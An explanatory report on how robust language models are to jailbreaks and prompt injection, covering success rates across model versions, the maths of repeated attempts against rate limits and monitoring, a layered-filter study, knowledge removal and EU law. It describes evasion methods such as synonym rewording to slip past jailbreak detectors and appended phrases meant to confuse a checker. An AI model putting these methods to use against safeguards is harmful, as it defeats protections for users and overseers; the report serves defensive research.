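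| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser agent, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The first row comes from a post in which Anthropic describes an attacker that combines techniques known to work, and the others come from system cards that VentureBeat reported on. The tests differ, so the first column is not evidence that robustness declined. In the May test, the rate was lower for Opus 4.8 (31.5%) than for the older Sonnet 4.6 (50.7%), so the attacks had probably become stronger.

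An attack's success depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Repeated attempts raise an attack's success rate, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

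The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, by July 2026, browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The trend looks real, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Gray Swan's contest organisers also give developers the successful attacks on their own models, so a later model could do well partly because its developer trained it on similar attacks.

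OpenAI's disclosures are harder to compare over time. Its card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, covered prompt injection through one route, using attacks OpenAI already knew. In August it added results to the card for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely succeeded, while those arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, calls that model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks and prompt injections but gives no figures for either. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

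Outsiders can find failures in a model that did well on its developer's tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a new safety-training method and benchmark results to support it. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that several groups of researchers said they had jailbroken the model.

### Whole systems and changing versions

Most laboratory experiments attack a single model, while a deployed service usually adds classifiers, account checks and monitoring, which can change the results considerably. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the external biological classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous requests, while the versions with all the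 production safeguards refused every one. An outsider testing only the complete service would not have noticed that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared.

OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio reported the problem, and the new version refused every request even without the classifiers. The public knows about this repair because SecureBio wrote about it. When a developer makes such a change without announcing it, a jailbreak may stop working from one day to the next, and researchers who try to reproduce it may doubt that it ever worked.

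A single report led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. After the release, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, and it restored access on 1 July.

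The 99% figure covers one known technique and does not include attackers who adapt to the new classifier. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

Anthropic also points out that the industry has no agreed scale for jailbreak severity. Without one, a jailbreak that reveals public information and one that helps build a weapon each count as one failure. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of harmful task it covers, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

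Public claims of success aren't a reliable count of working jailbreaks either. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that when a researcher presented examples of a jailbreak, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Public claims probably also miss some jailbreaks, because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to keep quiet about what works. The bug-bounty company 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and has an interest in there being many, said it already held 11 for Fable 5 when one made headlines.

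### Small rewordings and new prompts

The spam and algospeak cases resemble word-level adversarial examples most closely, because the change in wording leaves the filter's correct answer the same. A message with added good words is still spam, and a post that uses a coded term can still break the rules. But synonym attacks don't test these changes. The added words need not relate to the message, and coded terms get their meaning from the people who use them, so a certificate that covers every listed synonym would not cover either change.

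Most recorded failures of chat models and agents do not resemble word-level attacks. A prompt injection adds new instructions rather than rewording existing text, and FAR.AI's program assembles whole prompts from known techniques. In the prompt-injection contest, the largest group of near-identical successful attacks had 63 members, all written by one participant, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The small changes between them adapted a working prompt to new targets, whereas a synonym attack uses small changes to cause the failure itself.

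Public records don't show how many failures come from small rewordings and how many from new prompts. System cards and government reports sort failures by model, topic, setting or effort, and none of the four scores in Anthropic's draft scale measures how much of a prompt the attacker changed. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, but these describe the attacker's approach, not how much an attack differs from an earlier attempt.

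The missing information may exist, because the contest's organisers recorded unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones and gave the full data to the UK institute and its US counterpart. A researcher at either one could compare each success with the same participant's last failure against the same model and count how many words had changed. They would have to run both versions several times, because many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. Otherwise, they might attribute a success to a changed word when it was due to chance.

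## Does safe deployment require worst-case robustness?

The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, yet developers keep releasing such systems. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on the sense in which safe deployment requires robustness. On the strictest reading, nobody should deploy a model if any input makes it fail. A more moderate reading is that a model needs more robustness the more harm its failures could do. A third reading is only that robustness is one safeguard among several, and that the whole system has to be safe even if the model sometimes fails.

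### The case for each standard

Requiring worst-case robustness makes most sense when a single failure could be disastrous and irreversible. A developer can't recall instructions for a weapon after someone has read them. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, and attackers share what they find, so one attack can work on all of them. If the possible harm is great enough, even a tiny failure rate may be unacceptable.

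Probably no language model could meet this standard. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even when a model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The standard would also rule out a spam filter that catches 95% of spam, even though its users are better off with it. Having people do the job instead wouldn't meet the standard either, because people can be fooled too.

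A proportional standard allows the spam filter but sets a stricter requirement for a system that advises on drug doses. It also accounts for the accuracy lost and the needless refusals added when a system is made robust. Jia and colleagues found that training a network on interval bounds lowered its accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89% to 81% but raised its accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 75%. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network does less harm overall once attackers write more than about 11% of the reviews. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, that threshold falls to about 1%.

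This calculation requires estimates of how often attackers will show up and how much harm they could do. A company can estimate both from experience for spam, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. In that case, a cautious developer may end up applying something close to the strict standard.

The case for relying on several safeguards is that a wrong output usually causes harm only if someone receives it and acts on it before anyone intervenes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a voice assistant could notify its owner of every command it receives, which would expose hidden commands without making the speech recogniser more robust. Companies also use malware detectors that they assume a motivated attacker can fool, in places where few attackers have much reason to try. Relying on other safeguards works only if they don't fail along with the model.

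### Average failure rates and repeated attempts

A service can look safe on average and still give an attacker the harmful answers they want. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day. One attacker sends 1,000 of them, each with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and none of the other requests produces one. The attacker then gets about ten harmful answers a day, even though the service is safe on about 99.999% of requests.

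If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 1,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 63.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

A service can limit how many tries an attacker gets, as well as the chance that each try succeeds. If it bans an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has a 9.6% chance of succeeding before the ban. The attacker can open new accounts, but will need about ten on average. If each account costs $5, a success costs about $50. That would stop a spammer who earns 20 cents per message, but not someone who wants to build a weapon.

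A rate limit slows an attacker down. At 50 tries a day and a 0.01% chance of success per try, the first success takes 200 days on average.

Monitoring turns the attack into a race. Suppose each failed try has a probability *q* of getting the attacker excluded for good. The chance that they succeed first is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try and a 5% chance of being excluded after each failure wins about 17% of the time. Raising the chance of exclusion to 20% cuts this to about 5%. Making the model 100 times harder to fool, with the chance of exclusion still at 5%, cuts it to 0.2%. A model with known weaknesses can therefore be reasonably safe if the service catches attackers much faster than they succeed.

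Gilmer and colleagues think such limits are realistic. A social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a pornographic image, and its users can report what the classifier misses. But none of this helps when attackers can run their own copy of the model, because they can then try as often as they like.

The formulas also hold only if tries are independent. *A Research Agenda* (2019) argues that security researchers should stop relying on this assumption. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same text, a spammer who has found one message that passes can send it again and it will always pass. The paper suggests models that change each time they run, and shows that a simple version stops a simple attack of this kind, but it presents this as a direction for research rather than a finished defence. Dependence can also work against the attacker. In the Gray Swan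 test of Claude Opus 4.5, repeated attempts succeeded less often than independent ones would have.

### What real attackers have to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that researchers can learn much about security from tests that use small changes. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change to a given input, and found no convincing example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences for image classifiers had placed a similar restriction on attackers.

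Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, but the viewers don't mind odd cropping. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker.

A defence against small changes may give no protection against these attackers. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had managed to break with small pixel changes. When they changed the background as much as they liked but left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They also tried drawing a random line across the image, which required no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

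The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any defence that lowers accuracy on clean inputs, as training on interval bounds did, makes this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with the others about how to weigh such errors. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against several models. By this measure, a synonym that reliably gets scams past many filters is worse than a larger number of unpredictable mistakes. Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison of image classifiers, a robust model with lower accuracy on clean inputs was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the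 inputs.

For text, Gilmer and colleagues would advise starting with changes that people already make. They praise a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues built to withstand deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time. The filter still failed in the worst case, but it dealt with an attack its users faced.

### Why worst-case progress has been slow

Rando and colleagues also want researchers to be clear about what they are defending against, but they think artificial problems can be useful. The version of their paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models.

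Worst-case robustness is hard to achieve in language models partly because programs are poor at finding the inputs that cause the worst failures. With images, a program can follow the gradient and usually finds stronger attacks than a person does. People still find stronger attacks on language models, for example by inventing a persona or misleading the model over several turns, while automated searches tend to produce gibberish. A developer therefore can't generate the strongest attacks automatically and train against them. If the model's parameters are public, attackers can also retrain it to remove its refusals.

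Robustness evaluations can also be unreliable. Many automatic judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence whose output filter works much like the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same harmful answers. Unannounced updates to commercial models also make results hard to reproduce.

Rando and colleagues conclude that no existing type of defence for language models provides formally quantifiable security. This is slightly too strong, since Chen and colleagues certified guard models, though only against changes to about two tokens.

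Rando and colleagues also answer the objection that progress looks slow only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that the real problems matter, but reply that people who can't solve a precisely stated problem have little hope of solving a vague one.

Others hope to find patterns inside a model that signal harmful output and to block them whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues answer that researchers once tried to detect adversarial images in similar ways, and that later attacks broke those detectors. Attacks have already bypassed some of the newer methods for language models.

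Another objection is that extra safeguards may reduce the risk enough for safe deployment. Rando and colleagues agree that such safeguards have clearly protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems, so weaknesses can go unnoticed until someone exploits them.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this is mostly progress on average failures, and that most models still produce harmful content under attack. The UK institute's tests fit both views: its experts took much longer to break a later system than an earlier one, but they broke both. The added difficulty brings developers little closer to the strict standard, but it matters a great deal for the other two, since a longer search costs more and gives monitors more time to notice it.

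### Synonyms as a minimum test

Rando and colleagues advise researchers to say whether they are exposing a real vulnerability or trying to understand robustness. For understanding robustness, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems. In image research, defending against pixel changes within a fixed limit was such a problem. Withstanding these changes was "necessary" but "not sufficient" for robustness, and the fixed limit let researchers compare defences. They mention limited changes to a sentence as a possible equivalent for language models.

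Synonym substitution can test the robustness of moderation filters and guard models, because a filter that a good synonym can fool is not robust against people who can rewrite the whole message. But TextFooler and similar programs often chose poor replacements, so someone has to check them.

Most of this difficulty doesn't arise with drug names, because physicians can check each pair of brand and generic names in advance. If a medical question mentions ten drugs, each with two such names, it has only 1,024 versions. A tester can run them all and find out whether the model ever changes its answer, and no better attack could overturn that result.

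Passing the test proves much less. A filter that withstands every synonym swap may still miss a scam that a language model has entirely rewritten, and most recorded jailbreaks use new prompts. Developers could also train for the test. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences against small pixel changes came from optimising directly for robustness to those changes, and seem not to carry over to other kinds. Similarly, Yoo and Qi's training on reworded texts barely helped against TextFooler on short reviews and entailment. The test is therefore more informative if developers keep it out of training.

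A system that fails a synonym test may still be safe enough to use. For example, a filter with a few such weaknesses may be good enough if senders get only ten tries and each message that gets through does little harm.

### How layers fail

A word-level attack from November 2026 tested a system with several layers of checks. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) puts two checks in front of a chat model. One blocks requests that closely resemble any of about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts. The other uses a language model to compare each request with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak methods. A third check compares the chat model's answer with about 900 answers from earlier jailbreaks.

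The researchers started with 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak built-in safeguards. Another language model replaced words in each prompt with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once the prompt no longer resembled the known jailbreak prompts.

| Stage | Reworded prompts | Original prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Passed the comparison with known prompts | 232 (16.1%) | – |
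| Passed both checks on the request | 48 (3.3%) | about 99 (6.9%) |
| Jailbroke the chat model | 20 (1.4%) | about 71 (4.9%) |

The second check stopped 184 of the 232 prompts that had passed the first, so the extra layer clearly helped. But the search for new words used feedback only from the first check. The researchers wanted the new words to preserve the intent of each jailbreak, but the search didn't test whether the reworded prompts passed the second check or still worked on the chat model. They did worse than the originals, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the new words weakened whatever had made the jailbreaks effective. An attacker who tried both versions of each prompt would have succeeded with at least 71 prompts. An attacker who tested each rewording against the whole system could have kept only those that passed every check and still worked. Adaptive attacks of that kind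 defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

A cruder attack got more prompts past the checks on requests. Without any search, Chang and colleagues ended each original prompt with stock phrases meant to confuse the checker. The most effective combination of phrases raised the share of missed prompts from 6.9% to 14.1%. They think the phrases disguised the jailbreak rather than taking control of the checker, and they don't report how many of these prompts still worked on the chat model.

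Layers add less protection when they miss the same attacks. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get through both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both checks miss the same ones. Chang and colleagues measured this on prompts that they knew would produce harmful answers. The checks on requests missed 13.7% of the prompts, and the check on answers caught only 15.9% of those missed, so 11.5% got through the whole system.

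The system also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, including one for a day's itinerary in Rome that resembled an entry in a public collection of jailbreaks. Running all the checks took about ten seconds and cost 0.9 cents per request. The high detection rates may not carry over to new attacks, because some stored prompts were made with the same methods as the test prompts. Chang and colleagues also deliberately used old, weak chat models to see what the outer layers contribute.

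### Removing dangerous knowledge

If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, no wording of the request can get it to explain how. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), because anyone can then run the model without outside filters, account bans or rate limits.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions.

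The removal had a modest effect. Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the new one is far better at hacking even after the cut. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report, and that outsiders didn't yet have the weights to check its figures.

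Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming, and finding flaws in software draws on many of the same skills. Rando and colleagues describe a similar conflict in biology, where a developer may want a model to know virology but nothing about biological weapons. They also warn that a model may still have information it fails to produce. Leaving material out of training from the start avoids part of this problem, but someone with the weights can still train the model on it.

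Removal is therefore likely to work better for narrow facts, such as the steps for making a particular weapon, than for a general skill. It does not help with a spam filter or a medical system, whose mistakes do not come from excess knowledge.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). It does not require them to handle every possible input correctly.

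The article treats accidents and attacks separately. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers make the same distinction. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, and developers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. For attacks, the article names adversarial examples and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". These measures should suit the circumstances and the risks, which allows safeguards outside the model. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article does not explicitly require them to state its robustness.

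These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

Technical standards are supposed to define what "appropriate" means in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it has asked the European standards bodies for specifications on robustness and cybersecurity, and that developers who follow an approved standard can be presumed to comply with the law. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has sections on adversarial attacks, threats to large language models, assumptions about what an attacker knows, and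 criteria for passing a test. Public consultation on the draft ran until 14 July 2026, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026).

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from the same month, lists a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but it lists the standards on evaluating language systems and on testing AI as still in development. A company that wants to sell a model for screening job applications therefore has to decide for itself which rewordings to test and how many tries to give the attacker.
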